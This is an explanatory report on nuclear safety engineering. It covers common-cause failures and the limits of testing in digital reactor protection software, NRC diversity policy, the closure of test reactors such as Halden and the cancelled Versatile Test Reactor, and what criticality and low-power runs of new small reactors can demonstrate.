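Analogue parts wear out and suppliers stop making them. EPRI's *Guideline for Performing Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessments for Digital Upgrades* (2004) describes operators replacing these parts with digital equipment to control costs. A digital channel can also check itself for faults many times an hour. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, a paper to the NRC's commissioners, Dorman (2022) wrote that digital systems increase reliability but can introduce new ways for redundant equipment to fail together.

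### Four channels with the same mistake

A typical protection system has four channels, each with its own sensors, computer and power supply, and it shuts the reactor down if any two of them call for it. Suppose each channel breaks down at random on one demand in 1,000, independently of the others. The shutdown then fails only if at least three channels are broken at once. There are four ways to pick three channels, so the chance is about

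4 × (1/1,000)³ = 4 in a billion

This is why engineers install four of everything. It works because valves, sensors and circuit boards wear out at different times.

Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the first day, and every copy has them. For example, a programmer might tell the computer to ignore any temperature that jumps by more than 50°C in a second, because such a jump usually means a broken sensor. If the temperature really jumps that fast in an accident, all four sensors will report it correctly and all four computers will ignore it. If this happens in one demand out of 10,000, the system fails 25,000 times as often as the calculation for random breakdowns suggests. Adding a fifth channel with the same program would not help.

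This is a common-cause failure, like the one that moisture caused in Fort St. Vrain's control rods and their backup. The sources of such failures in NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers on digital systems, include identical copies of software, identical requirements, which can be wrong even if each team programs them well, and unnoticed interactions between connected systems. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in its 2022 letter on *SECY-22-0076*, listed others that analogue equipment does not have, such as a processor that locks up without any sign of trouble.

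A shared fault can also make every channel act when nothing is wrong, which may be just as serious for a passive reactor. If software opened the AP1000's large vent valves at full power, it would cause the kind of coolant loss the valves are meant to manage.

### What 30,000 clean tests would show

Engineers can't test every combination of inputs. Four sensors with 4,096 possible readings each can produce about 280 trillion combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take nine years. Those tests would cover only a single instant, and most protection programs also use earlier readings.

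Engineers cannot test software at a few points and trust the results in between. A program that responds correctly to readings of 300°C and 302°C may fail at 301°C, whereas a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that engineers gain much of their confidence in other products by overloading them, and that this rarely works for software because there is usually no single stress to increase.

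Software that cannot be fully tested can still be tested on a sample of the demands it might face. A protection system acts only when something goes wrong, so the natural measure of its reliability is its chance of failing on demand. By the rule of three, claiming fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. In each test, a simulator has to feed the computer the changing sensor readings of an accident. If each test takes five minutes, all 30,000 would take about 104 days of continuous testing, which is feasible for a developer.

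Three problems make this testing difficult. The tests have to resemble the demands that the plant will place on the software, in roughly the right proportions, and a new reactor has no record of those demands. A five-minute test also starts with a freshly reset computer, so it would miss a counter that overflows after eight months of running. Finally, if test 20,000 fails, correcting the fault creates a new program, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the software for a long time again seems to be the only way to be confident that the correction has not introduced another fault.

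One failure in 10,000 demands may not be good enough either. If a reactor needs an automatic shutdown once a year and a failed shutdown always damages the core, that rate alone would reach the NRC's benchmark of one core-damage event in 10,000 years. Keeping the risk from failed shutdowns to a thousandth of the benchmark would require fewer than one failure in 10 million demands, and demonstrating that would take 30 million tests without a failure. At five minutes each, the tests would take 285 years on one simulator, or a year on 285 simulators. That much computing is conceivable, but nobody could show that the mix of simulated accidents was accurate enough to support a claim of one failure in 10 million demands.

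### Why stronger claims cannot be tested

Butler and Finelli made the general case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), with flight control in mind. An aircraft computer works continuously, and regulators expect catastrophic failures to be extraordinarily rare. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is to be one in a billion, the average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

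Finding and removing bugs, then extrapolating the improvement, can still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed. But finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

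They conceded that slow systems are easier to test. A system that receives one input a month could reach the same target after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Reactor shutdown systems benefit somewhat because real demands on them are rare, but each realistic test takes minutes, so the benefit is much smaller than the 16-day figure suggests.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They assumed an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing. For such a person, the chance that it will run for a further time t after a clean run of t₀ is

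t₀ / (t + t₀)

so there is an even chance that it will fail before it has doubled its record. A thousand clean hours therefore support an even bet on the next thousand hours. To conclude from the same test that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer would essentially have to believe it beforehand.

That belief might come from experience with similar products. Engineers have seen many similar bridge and pump components and understand what makes them fail. A software company can point to other programs it has written by the same method. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next program also succeeds, after n successes in n attempts, as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 92%, which leaves a one-in-12 chance that this particular program misses its target. Mathematical proof that a program matches its specification rules out some kinds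 of error, but the specification may still describe the reactor incorrectly.

Software that cannot be fully tested may still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that some complex programs, such as those in American telephone switches, have turned out to be extremely dependable, but they argue that nobody could have demonstrated this before the programs went into service. For a reactor, a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands is near the limit of what testing alone can support.

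### Twenty-seven programmers and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a vote among the programs decides the output. The idea is that different programs might fail on different occasions. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli showed that this would make extreme reliability achievable, but that the result depends entirely on the failures being independent.

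In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote a program to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and checked every result against a separate program that had already passed several million tests.

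Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Given their individual failure rates, independent programs would have failed together on only about 126 cases. The actual number was about ten times as high, a difference far too large to be chance.

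Some pairs were much worse than that. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of those cases. If their failures had been independent, they would have been expected to fail together less than once. A system that acted when either program called for it would have been no better than version 8 alone. Version 3, also from Virginia, failed 2,297 times and shared 325 of those failures with version 20. Pairing those two would have cut the failures to about a third of version 20's 936, a useful reduction but far smaller than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

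The shared faults came from shared misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Littlewood and Strigini describe a subtler reason. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input suggests that the input is difficult and that another program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never met.

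Critics could object that most of the programmers had little professional experience and that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had also made several of the common mistakes, and that in practice only small, critical pieces of software would be written more than once. They cautioned that their result might not extend to other problems, and concluded only that the technique might be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that writing several versions brings some improvement, but no agreement on how much.

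A licence applicant cannot put "some improvement" into a calculation, and Butler and Finelli showed that experiments are unlikely to supply a number. If a single version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million, testers could watch them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and calculate a joint rate about 300 times too low.

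Cost used to discourage developers from writing several versions. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again because language models can write programs cheaply. Anyone who wants to use these programs in a protection system would want to know whether programs from one model share more mistakes than those of 27 students.

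### The NRC's policy: assume that the software fails

NRC reviewers do not ask applicants to prove that their software is almost perfect. Regulators were concerned about failures that could disable redundant equipment together before reactors used software. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission asked manufacturers to look for such failures, and its 1971 design criteria called for different kinds of component or measurement "to the extent practical". The agency began receiving applications with digital protection systems in the 1970s.

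In July 1993 the Commission set a policy for digital systems. For each accident in the safety report, applicants had to calculate what would happen if a shared fault disabled the software in every channel. They could use realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones, because the Commission considered such failures unlikely enough to fall outside the normal design basis. If the shared fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that served the same purpose, with documented reasons why the fault was unlikely to affect the backup too.

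The diverse means does not have to be a second computer. An operator with a switch may be enough in an accident that develops over an hour, but an accident that needs the rods in the core within seconds calls for an automatic backup. The policy also required displays and manual controls in the control room, independent of the main system. The NRC's staff had wanted these to be safety-grade and hardwired, but the commissioners dropped the safety-grade requirement and made hardwiring general guidance, to be judged case by case.

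By 2022 the staff thought the policy was too rigid in requiring a diverse means wherever a shared fault could disable an important function, even if the function was hardly ever needed. In May 2023 the Commission approved a change, and Veil (2023) issued the new text in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. Applicants may now use a risk calculation to show that a particular failure does not matter much. If the failure is significant for risk, they need either a diverse means or a convincing case for some other protection.

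Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to reliably estimate how often a shared software fault occurs. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore not accept a claim that good design practices had made such faults rarer by some factor. Applicants have to assume a deliberately high failure rate and check whether the plant still looks safe. Suppose the assumed rate is one failure in 1,000 demands. If the plant needs the function once in 5,000 years, the added risk is one event in 5 million years, and NRC guidance treats an increase in core-damage frequency below one in a million years as very small. If the plant needs the function every year, the result is one event in 1,000 years, and the applicant needs a backup.

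The restriction is consistent with the arguments from 1993, since it keeps applicants from claiming reliability that nobody can test. The main weakness is the assumed rate, because an applicant has to justify it as a high estimate with little operating data to check it against.

The Nuclear Energy Institute had also asked for a risk-based option on the independent control-room displays. The staff refused, because operators could not take over from failed software without those displays. The commissioners were more flexible, and under the final text an applicant may propose a different approach if the plant has "a commensurate level of safety". This matters for developers of small reactors who may not want a conventional control room.

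### Four reactors, four backups

Regulators elsewhere have tended to insist on simple backups. Sizewell B, a British pressurized-water reactor that started up in 1995, has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one that uses magnetic switching elements and no software. Either system can shut the reactor down after a common fault, such as the loss of a pump. The two work so differently that it is hard to think of one design mistake that would disable both, unless engineers designed them to the same wrong requirements.

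The EPR, a large French-designed reactor, originally relied more heavily on computers. In November 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators said in a joint statement that its safety systems were too closely connected to the systems that run the plant day to day. They were concerned more about independence than about bugs, because a backup is little use if it receives its signals through the system that has failed. For Britain the designers added a safety system that does not use computers, and the Finnish plant, Olkiluoto 3, has a hardwired backup.

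Westinghouse's AP1000 has a digital main system and a separate diverse actuation system, which can drop the rods and start the passive cooling. The backup is not safety-grade, as the 1993 policy permits, and its automatic part acts only if both of its channels agree. This makes an unneeded activation less likely, but it also means that one broken channel can keep the backup from acting automatically.

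NuScale has no separate backup of this kind. Its protection system uses field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits engineers configure with design software. The chips do not run programs in the ordinary sense. Half of the redundant channels use one type of chip and half use another, so a flaw in one type or its design tools should leave the other half working.

NuScale's solution is the cheapest to build and the closest to the arrangement that Knight and Leveson tested. Using different chips protects against faults in the chips and tools, but not against a requirement that is wrong for both halves. NRC guidance counts logic written for such chips as software, so the NRC's concern about identical copies still applies within each half. NuScale's reactor can tolerate more delay than most because it needs no pumps to cool the core, which makes the weaker form of diversity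 easier to accept. Sizewell B's two unrelated technologies provide more protection, but the operator has to maintain both for decades.

### Cost, delay and a simpler circuit

The industry has reason to complain about the expense. According to EPRI, operators must be able to upgrade their equipment cost-effectively, and a diverse backup makes that harder. A second system needs its own design, spare parts and trained staff, and it can shut the plant down unnecessarily. These expenses may lead operators to keep ageing analogue equipment for longer, which has risks too. Settling the design of the digital systems was also one of the causes of delay at Olkiluoto 3, an EPR where construction started in 2005 and regular production only in 2023.

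Regulators can fairly reply that the designers caused much of the Finnish delay. In 2008 the head of Finland's nuclear regulator wrote to Areva, the EPR's supplier, that he could see no real progress on the design of the control and protection systems. Leaving the question until the plant is half built makes it expensive to resolve.

The 2023 change also addresses part of the complaint, since an applicant no longer has to back up functions that hardly affect the risk. Where a backup is still necessary, it can be very simple, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards favours manual controls that don't depend on software. A simple enough backup can be tested completely, unlike the computer it backs up. A circuit with 16 on-off inputs and no memory has 65,536 possible input combinations, and a technician with an automatic tester checking five a second could get through them all in under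 four hours.

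## Where can the tests still be done?

A technician can test a simple backup circuit on a workbench, but engineers need neutrons to find out how fuel or steel ages in a reactor. They can get them from a materials test reactor, which usually generates no electricity and has a core designed to send as many neutrons as possible through small samples.

### Producing decades of damage in a few years

Neutrons damage metal by knocking its atoms out of place. Metallurgists measure this in displacements per atom, the average number of times each atom has moved. Dislodging an iron atom takes about 40 electronvolts, and a neutron can pass at most about 7% of its energy to the atom in one collision, so the neutron needs roughly 600 electronvolts to do any direct damage. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Versatile Test Reactor Environmental Impact Statement* (2022), slow neutrons generally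 carry less than 0.25 electronvolts and fast ones between 100,000 and 10 million. A single fast neutron can dislodge hundreds of atoms. Slow neutrons do some damage indirectly, when a nucleus absorbs one and recoils.

A realistic test of fast-reactor fuel also requires fast neutrons. Uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons so readily that few reach the middle of a fuel pin, and most of the heat is produced near the surface. In a fast reactor, heat is produced almost evenly across the pin. A test with slow neutrons therefore produces the wrong temperatures inside the fuel, even if the total power is right.

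A steel part that takes 5 displacements per atom a year would accumulate 200 over 40 years. A test reactor that delivers 30 a year could give a sample the same dose in less than seven years, but the sample would have spent only that long in hot sodium instead of 40 years. Corrosion and creep (slow stretching under load) depend on time as well as dose, so developers have to study them separately.

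### What Halden could measure

The Halden reactor in Norway specialized in fuel for light-water reactors. The Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) ran it from 1959, and a programme shared by about 20 countries provided about 60% of the money. Its neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second, was modest, but the reactor was valuable because staff could take measurements while it was running.

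*Post-Halden Reactor Irradiation Testing for ATF* (Jensen, Wachs and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. Technicians cut a segment from a rod that had spent years in a commercial power station, fitted it with instruments and resealed it. Many of the instruments used a small iron core that moved inside electrical coils and changed the voltage. Depending on where they were attached to the rod, they measured the gas pressure inside it or how far the fuel had swollen. The segment then went into one of about ten loops, which reproduced the water temperature, pressure and chemistry of a power station. Operators changed one rod's power without disturbing the rest of the core by varying the pressure of helium-3, a gas that absorbs neutrons, in a coil around the rod.

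Halden also simulated accidents in which a reactor loses coolant. Most early tests of this kind used fresh fuel, but power stations now run their fuel for much longer. The fourth test in a later Halden series used a rod segment with a burnup of 92 megawatt-days per kilogram, meaning nearly 10% of its uranium atoms had split, about twice the usual share. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Significance of the Halden IFA-650 LOCA Test Results* (2010), the cladding ballooned and burst, and the fuel broke into fragments and scattered. Tests on fresh pellets could not have shown how severely such fuel fragments.

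### Why Halden closed, and what went with it

IFE's board permanently closed the Halden reactor in June 2018. World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned* reported that IFE had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear work in seven years and decided it could not carry the risk alone. Private customers had also been ordering fewer tests.

When Halden closed, the world lost its only reactor rig for simulating coolant loss. Jensen and colleagues estimated that the light-water loops in all the other reactors they surveyed had about half of Halden's capacity. None of those reactors could change the power of a test rod as Halden did, although the equipment for this at the Belgian reactor BR2 was expected to be repaired. They still concluded that the closure did not seriously threaten the US programme for accident-tolerant fuels, which resist damage longer if cooling fails. They proposed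 measures that included about $20 million of extra spending in 2019 on loops, power changes and the refitting of used rods. They thought the capacity that the wider industry had used would be harder to replace.

Their first recommendation was to work with Halden's staff before the expertise dispersed. IFE finished preserving the data in 2023, and member countries can now consult the archive, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Reactor Project*. The project ends in December 2026.

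Some of Halden's results are unusable. IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation*, which followed a tip-off in 2019, found that data or test setups had been changed in violation of the customers' specifications in five projects for four customers between 1995 and 2003. Three of the customers said this had not affected safety at any plant, and the fourth neither confirmed nor denied it. The investigators cleared the joint international programme. The misconduct was well hidden, and a peer review like the one Argonne uses for its old metal-fuel data might have missed it, because the reviewers start from the laboratory's own records.

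### The Versatile Test Reactor

Halden could not have tested fuel for fast reactors, and the United States had shut down its own fast test reactors in the early 1990s. In a law signed in September 2018, Congress told the Department of Energy to build a new fast test reactor by the end of 2025 if practicable.

The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision for the Final Versatile Test Reactor Environmental Impact Statement* (2022) describes the Versatile Test Reactor (VTR), which would have stood at Idaho National Laboratory and produced 300 megawatts of heat but no electricity. Its designers based it on General Electric's sodium-cooled PRISM and chose a metal fuel made of uranium, plutonium and zirconium. Six positions in the core could have held experiments with live instruments, and others samples without them.

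The Versatile Test Reactor (VTR) had a target flux of at least 4 × 10¹⁵ fast neutrons per square centimetre per second. Jensen and colleagues list maximum fast fluxes of 5 × 10¹⁴ for the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) in Idaho and 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) in Tennessee. The VTR would therefore have had roughly eight times the flux of the ATR and nearly four times that of HFIR, although laboratories don't all use the same energy threshold for fast neutrons. It was meant to deliver at least 30 displacements per atom a year in seven litres of test space, with room for fuel up to a metre long.

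Cost was a problem from the start. *The “Versatile Fast Neutron Source”* (Lyman, 2018) reports that a House bill in February 2018 authorized nearly $2 billion over seven years. A year later, Lyman's organization, the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained department documents that roughly estimated the cost at $3.9–6.0 billion.

Congress gave the Versatile Test Reactor $35 million for 2018 and $65 million for 2019. The Department of Energy then asked for $295 million for 2021, according to Nuclear News' *“Critical decision” keeps Versatile Test Reactor on target* (2020). Congress gave the project nothing for 2022. The department formally decided in summer 2022 to build the reactor anyway, but never did. Its request for 2023 was only $45 million, the Energy Communities Alliance noted, for a project expected to cost at least $3 billion.

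### Was the new reactor worth the money?

Supporters of the Versatile Test Reactor argued that without it, American developers would depend on a rival. The Department of Energy said that only Russia had equivalent capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE formalises test reactor decision*. Supporters also argued that a commercial demonstration plant could not double as a test reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *Setting the record straight on the Versatile Test Reactor* explains that a test reactor has to make the most of its neutrons, while a demonstration plant has to make the most of its electricity. A power company also wants long, uninterrupted runs, whereas experimenters want to take samples out.

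Lyman (2019), in *There are Faster, Cheaper, Safer and More Reliable Alternatives*, argued that existing reactors could do much of the fast-neutron testing. Engineers could surround a sample in ATR or HFIR with a filter that absorbs slow neutrons and lets fast ones through. He cited a 2009 department assessment that this would cost about $100 million in 2019 dollars and take seven years. HFIR could then deliver about 20 displacements per atom a year. That was the minimum in the department's survey of users, although the department had cited the same survey to support a figure of 30 in its case for the VTR.

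The filtered HFIR would take ten years to reach a dose of 200, and the VTR would take 6.7. Lyman noted that a department study expected a reactor like the VTR to take 10 to 13 years to start. On those figures, a first test would finish 17 years after the decision in HFIR and 17 to 20 years after it in the VTR. The VTR would start to finish sooner only with a second round of tests.

Lyman's comparison is persuasive for small samples of metal, but it leaves out limits on space and access. HFIR's core is only 61 centimetres high, and in 2018 the reactor ran about seven 24-day cycles a year. A filter also does not provide a flowing sodium loop around a full-length fuel pin. According to the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee's *Report and Recommendations of NEAC Nuclear Reactor Technology (NRT) Subcommittee* (2015), potential users wanted a test reactor available more than 85% of the time. The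 Navy has priority at ATR, and HFIR belongs to the department's science office, so civilian reactor developers have to schedule their tests around both.

The committee also warned that a reactor meant to satisfy every user would be expensive and might still not reproduce any one technology fully. Lyman also objected that plutonium fuel creates a risk of theft for weapons. The VTR could have needed up to 34 tonnes of plutonium over 60 years. Given the VTR's price, trying the filter first would have been sensible. But the department's 2022 decision names only ATR and HFIR "without modification" as the likely domestic fallback, which is a weaker alternative than Lyman's.

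### What is left in late 2026

The table lists the main facilities. The entries for BR2 and for HFIR's schedule come from Jensen and colleagues' 2018 survey, and the Russian entries come from the Atlantic Council's *The imperative of the Versatile Test Reactor for nuclear innovation* (2023).

| Facility | Place | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) | Idaho | Water-cooled, mainly slow neutrons, with pressurized-water loops | In use in 2026; the Navy has priority |
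| High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) | Tennessee | Water-cooled, high flux, short core | In use; about 170 days a year in 2018 |
| TREAT | Idaho | Short bursts of power that imitate accidents | Restarted in 2017 |
| BR2 | Belgium | Water-cooled, high flux | In use in 2018 |
| Jules Horowitz Reactor | France | Water-cooled, high flux | Under construction; missed a planned 2022 start |
| BOR-60 | Russia | Sodium-cooled, fast neutrons | In use in 2023 |
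| MBIR | Russia | Fast neutrons | Under construction in 2023 |
| FIDES-II | Several countries | OECD programme of shared tests in existing reactors | Set up to continue work of the kind done at Halden |
| Heated loops and furnaces | Several countries | Electric heat, no neutrons | In use |

Unlike the others, TREAT is used to test whether fuel survives a sudden surge of power, not to age it. Operators send a burst of power through a sample that may already have spent years in another reactor. Experimenters can surround the sample with water, sodium or gas. In 2018 Idaho National Laboratory was also designing a rig for TREAT to replace Halden's tests of coolant loss. The plan depended on used fuel from power stations, which the state of Idaho was then refusing to admit because the department had missed a deadline for treating waste.

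Oak Ridge and the Swedish company Studsvik can simulate a loss of coolant in furnaces inside shielded rooms. The furnaces reproduce the temperatures and make the fuel rod burst, but they heat the fuel from outside instead of through fission. Electrically heated loops also lack fission, so they can reproduce sodium flow or the corrosion of steel by salt, but not the effects of radiation on either process.

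Neither the United States nor western Europe has a fast test reactor running. Japan has been preparing to restart its sodium-cooled Joyo reactor, which it shut in 2007. Russia has the capacity, but the advisory committee warned in 2015 that international policy could affect access to foreign reactors, and the Nuclear Energy Agency now lists Russia's participation in the Halden project as suspended. Western developers therefore have no ready source of new data on how cladding performs at 200 displacements per atom in a fast reactor, or on full-length metal fuel pins taken to high burnup with fast neutrons. For both, they rely heavily on old records from EBR-II and the Fast Flux Test Facility.

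There are not even old records for molten chloride fuel containing plutonium. Idaho National Laboratory announced in November 2026 that it would make such a fuel and irradiate it in ATR, according to The Vanguard USA's *INL to irradiate molten plutonium chloride fuel for ARPA-E*. The $7 million project is part of a federal programme that aims to cut the time needed to qualify a fuel from decades to less than seven years. ATR's neutrons are mostly slow, while most chloride reactors would use fast ones, so the test should reveal more about the salt's chemistry than about damage to the metal around it.

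### How developers manage without a fast reactor

Better modelling is the cheapest response and helps a developer choose which experiments to run, but it cannot replace measurements at radiation doses that nobody has tested.

Another approach is to make the fuel burn faster. For a cylinder of fuel with radius r and thermal conductivity k, which produces heat at a rate q in each unit of volume, the centre is hotter than the surface by

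ΔT = q r² / (4k)

Halving the width of a fuel pin lets it produce four times the heat per unit of volume with the same temperature difference between its center and surface. It can then reach a given burnup in a quarter of the time, but it needs more highly enriched uranium. OKDiario's *The world's most powerful test reactor in Idaho* describes an accelerated method developed at Idaho National Laboratory that uses highly enriched uranium. Lightbridge, which is developing metal fuel for light-water reactors, used this method for samples that came out of ATR in May 2026. The samples had to cool for several months before examination. A quicker test leaves less time for slow changes, and fission gas has a shorter path out of a thin pin, so the developer has to show that the results also apply to ordinary rods.

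Researchers can test structural metals with ions from an accelerator instead of neutrons. By 2014, the Department of Energy's network of shared facilities included ion-beam laboratories in Michigan and Wisconsin. At a typical rate of one displacement per atom every 1,000 seconds, a sample reaches 200 displacements per atom in just over two days and hardly becomes radioactive. But heavy ions penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre, so researchers cannot measure the sample's strength by pulling it apart, as they would with a normal test piece. The damage also builds up about a thousand times faster than it would have in the VTR, which gives displaced atoms less time to settle back. Ion tests are useful for ruling out bad alloys but provide only weak evidence that a good one will last.

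Developers can also apply to use the same network for free. FANCO (2026), which is designing a fast reactor cooled by lead and bismuth, won two such awards in August. Under one award, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory will help it test the hardness and strength of an alloy that has received only a low neutron dose. Such tests show how radiation damage begins, but a fast reactor's cladding has to withstand far more damage.

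The last option is to finish the testing in the first commercial reactor. Developers of light-water fuel already do something similar when they put a few trial rods in an ordinary power station and later remove them for examination. The operator of a fast reactor could place some pins where the flux is highest and limit the burnup of the rest until the results are in. If the leading pins take damage 1.5 times as fast as the average pin, they reach its three-year dose after two years, which gives a year's warning. A test reactor would give much more warning, and a bad result would force a commercial plant to replace its fuel early or run at lower power. An experiment at almost no power, such as the one Westinghouse completed in Nevada for its eVinci microreactor in August 2026, does too little damage to give any such warning.

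## What can a small test reactor prove?

Freedom Bunker (2026), a news site, counts the eVinci experiment in Nevada among seven new small reactors that first sustained a chain reaction in the United States in 2026. What such a test can prove depends on how much heat the reactor makes and for how long. A zero-power criticality test mainly tests the physics of the core. A low-power run begins to test the cooling, and only a long run at full power tests how fuel and metal age.

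### Zero power

In a zero-power or "cold" criticality, the core sustains a chain reaction without reaching full operating temperature and without a fluid carrying heat away, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026). The power is tiny but not zero. At 10 watts, a core containing two tonnes of graphite would take about 39 hours to warm by one degree, even if no heat escaped, and would split less than a tenth of a milligram of uranium in a week.

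Experimenters can still measure how much fuel the core needs, where the neutrons go and how much each control rod affects reactivity. To calibrate a rod, they withdraw it slightly and time the rise in power. With uranium-235 fuel, if power doubles about every 68 seconds, the core has gained a tenth of a dollar of reactivity.

These measurements can expose errors in a code. Suppose a code predicts that the core will go critical with a rod withdrawn 30 centimetres, but it actually does so at 34. If each centimetre is worth 0.05 dollars of reactivity, the code is wrong by 0.2 dollars, two-thirds of what EBR-II's core gained from full power to zero. A developer would want to know about an error that large before relying on the reactor to shut itself down.

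Valar Atomics, which is developing a helium-cooled reactor, tested a core called NOVA at the Nevada facility in November 2025. In a week the company ran ten critical arrangements and 26 subcritical ones, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*. Testing many arrangements is more useful than reaching criticality once, because a simulation code can match a single result by luck.

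Under section 50.43(e), results from a cold 10-watt test supply part of the data an applicant needs to check its computer codes, and they help show that the control rods absorb enough neutrons. They provide no evidence about cooling, because decay heat after such a run is less than a watt and some of the cooling equipment may not be working. For example, several microreactors use heat pipes, sealed tubes in which sodium carries heat by evaporating at the hot end and condensing at the cool end. Sodium melts at 98°C, so in a cold test it is solid and cannot carry heat this way.

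Westinghouse repeated its eVinci test with a hot core. The reactor went critical at 663°C on 3 September, and its core peaked at 1,011°C, a record for a reactivity measurement at the Nevada facility, according to the Department of Energy's *Westinghouse eVinci Microreactor Achieves Criticality Milestone* (2026). Comparing the hot and cold results shows how much reactivity the core loses as it warms, which matters for any design that relies on heat to stop the chain reaction.

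The hot test has two limits. The reactor was making almost no power, so the heat presumably came from outside the fuel and spread fairly evenly. In a working reactor the fuel is hotter than its surroundings, and the operators of EBR-II and the Fast Flux Test Facility had to measure the effects of fuel and coolant temperature separately. The test reactor was also one-fifth scale, so it lost a larger share of its neutrons than the full-size core would. Westinghouse therefore has to use its computer codes to predict the full-size core's behavior from the test results.

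### Low power

Once a reactor makes enough heat to warm its fuel, the chain reaction and the cooling start to affect each other. Section 50.43(e)(1)(ii) covers effects of this kind, so a low-power run can begin to supply evidence that a zero-power test cannot.

The evidence may be weak, though. In a reactor cooled by natural circulation, the square of the flow speed u is proportional to the coolant's temperature rise ΔT. The heat carried away, P, is proportional to u × ΔT. Combining the two gives

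ΔT ∝ P^(2/3)

At 1% of full power, the temperature rise is therefore 0.01^(2/3), or about 4.6%, of its normal value. A coolant that warms by 100°C at full power would warm by less than 5°C, so a 2°C thermometer error would be nearly half of the measurement. Friction is also relatively stronger in slow flow, so the formulas that matter at full power may go untested.

Valar's Ward 250 reactor in Utah shows how far initial test power can be below full power. The design could eventually produce 5 megawatts of electricity, which would take about 15 megawatts of heat at an efficiency of one-third. According to POWER, the initial test power is 100 kilowatts of heat, less than 1% of that. Valar said in June 2026 that it had begun raising power, with cooling, instruments and controls already in place. The company's statement that "criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering"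 is a fair description of what each stage shows.

### Full power, for months or years

Even full power doesn't immediately create the conditions of a mature reactor, because decay heat depends on how long the reactor has been running. A standard approximation for the fraction of full power that remains is

P / P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where T is the length of the run and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds.

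Aalo Atomics, a Texas company, says it plans to run its sodium-cooled Aalo-X reactor at 30 megawatts of heat, including a 100-hour endurance run. One day after a 100-hour run, the formula gives decay heat of 0.19% of full power, or 57 kilowatts. One day after a year-long run, it gives 0.47%, or 141 kilowatts. A passive cooling test after the short run would involve less than half the heat of one after the year-long run. Aalo also intends to run the reactor for many months, which would close most of this gap and show how the fuel behaves as it burns.

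Other developers plan shorter campaigns. Antares Nuclear wants to run its next heat-pipe-cooled reactor at full electrical power for six months in 2027. Radiant plans to run its one-megawatt Kaleidos for the equivalent of 60 days at full power, which would be about 3% of the life of a core that had to last five years. Westinghouse expects the commercial eVinci to run for eight years or more before refuelling.

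Only the reactor itself can show how ageing fuel, slow corrosion and changing heat removal combine in a given design. But developers can use results from irradiation tests, such as those for TRISO fuel, and rely on the test reactor for whatever the irradiation capsules could not reproduce.

### Hermes and the Abilene reactor

Developers can run a test reactor under an NRC licence before applying for a commercial licence. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation needed to protect safety and security on test reactors, but the developer still has to pass an NRC safety review.

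Kairos Power chose this route for Hermes, a reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that would produce 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity. It would use TRISO fuel in pebbles, cooled by molten fluoride salt. Kairos applied for a construction permit in 2021, and the NRC issued it in December 2023. Kairos poured the first safety-related concrete in May 2025 and planned to start the reactor in 2027. A second permit, from November 2024, covers Hermes 2, which would generate electricity.

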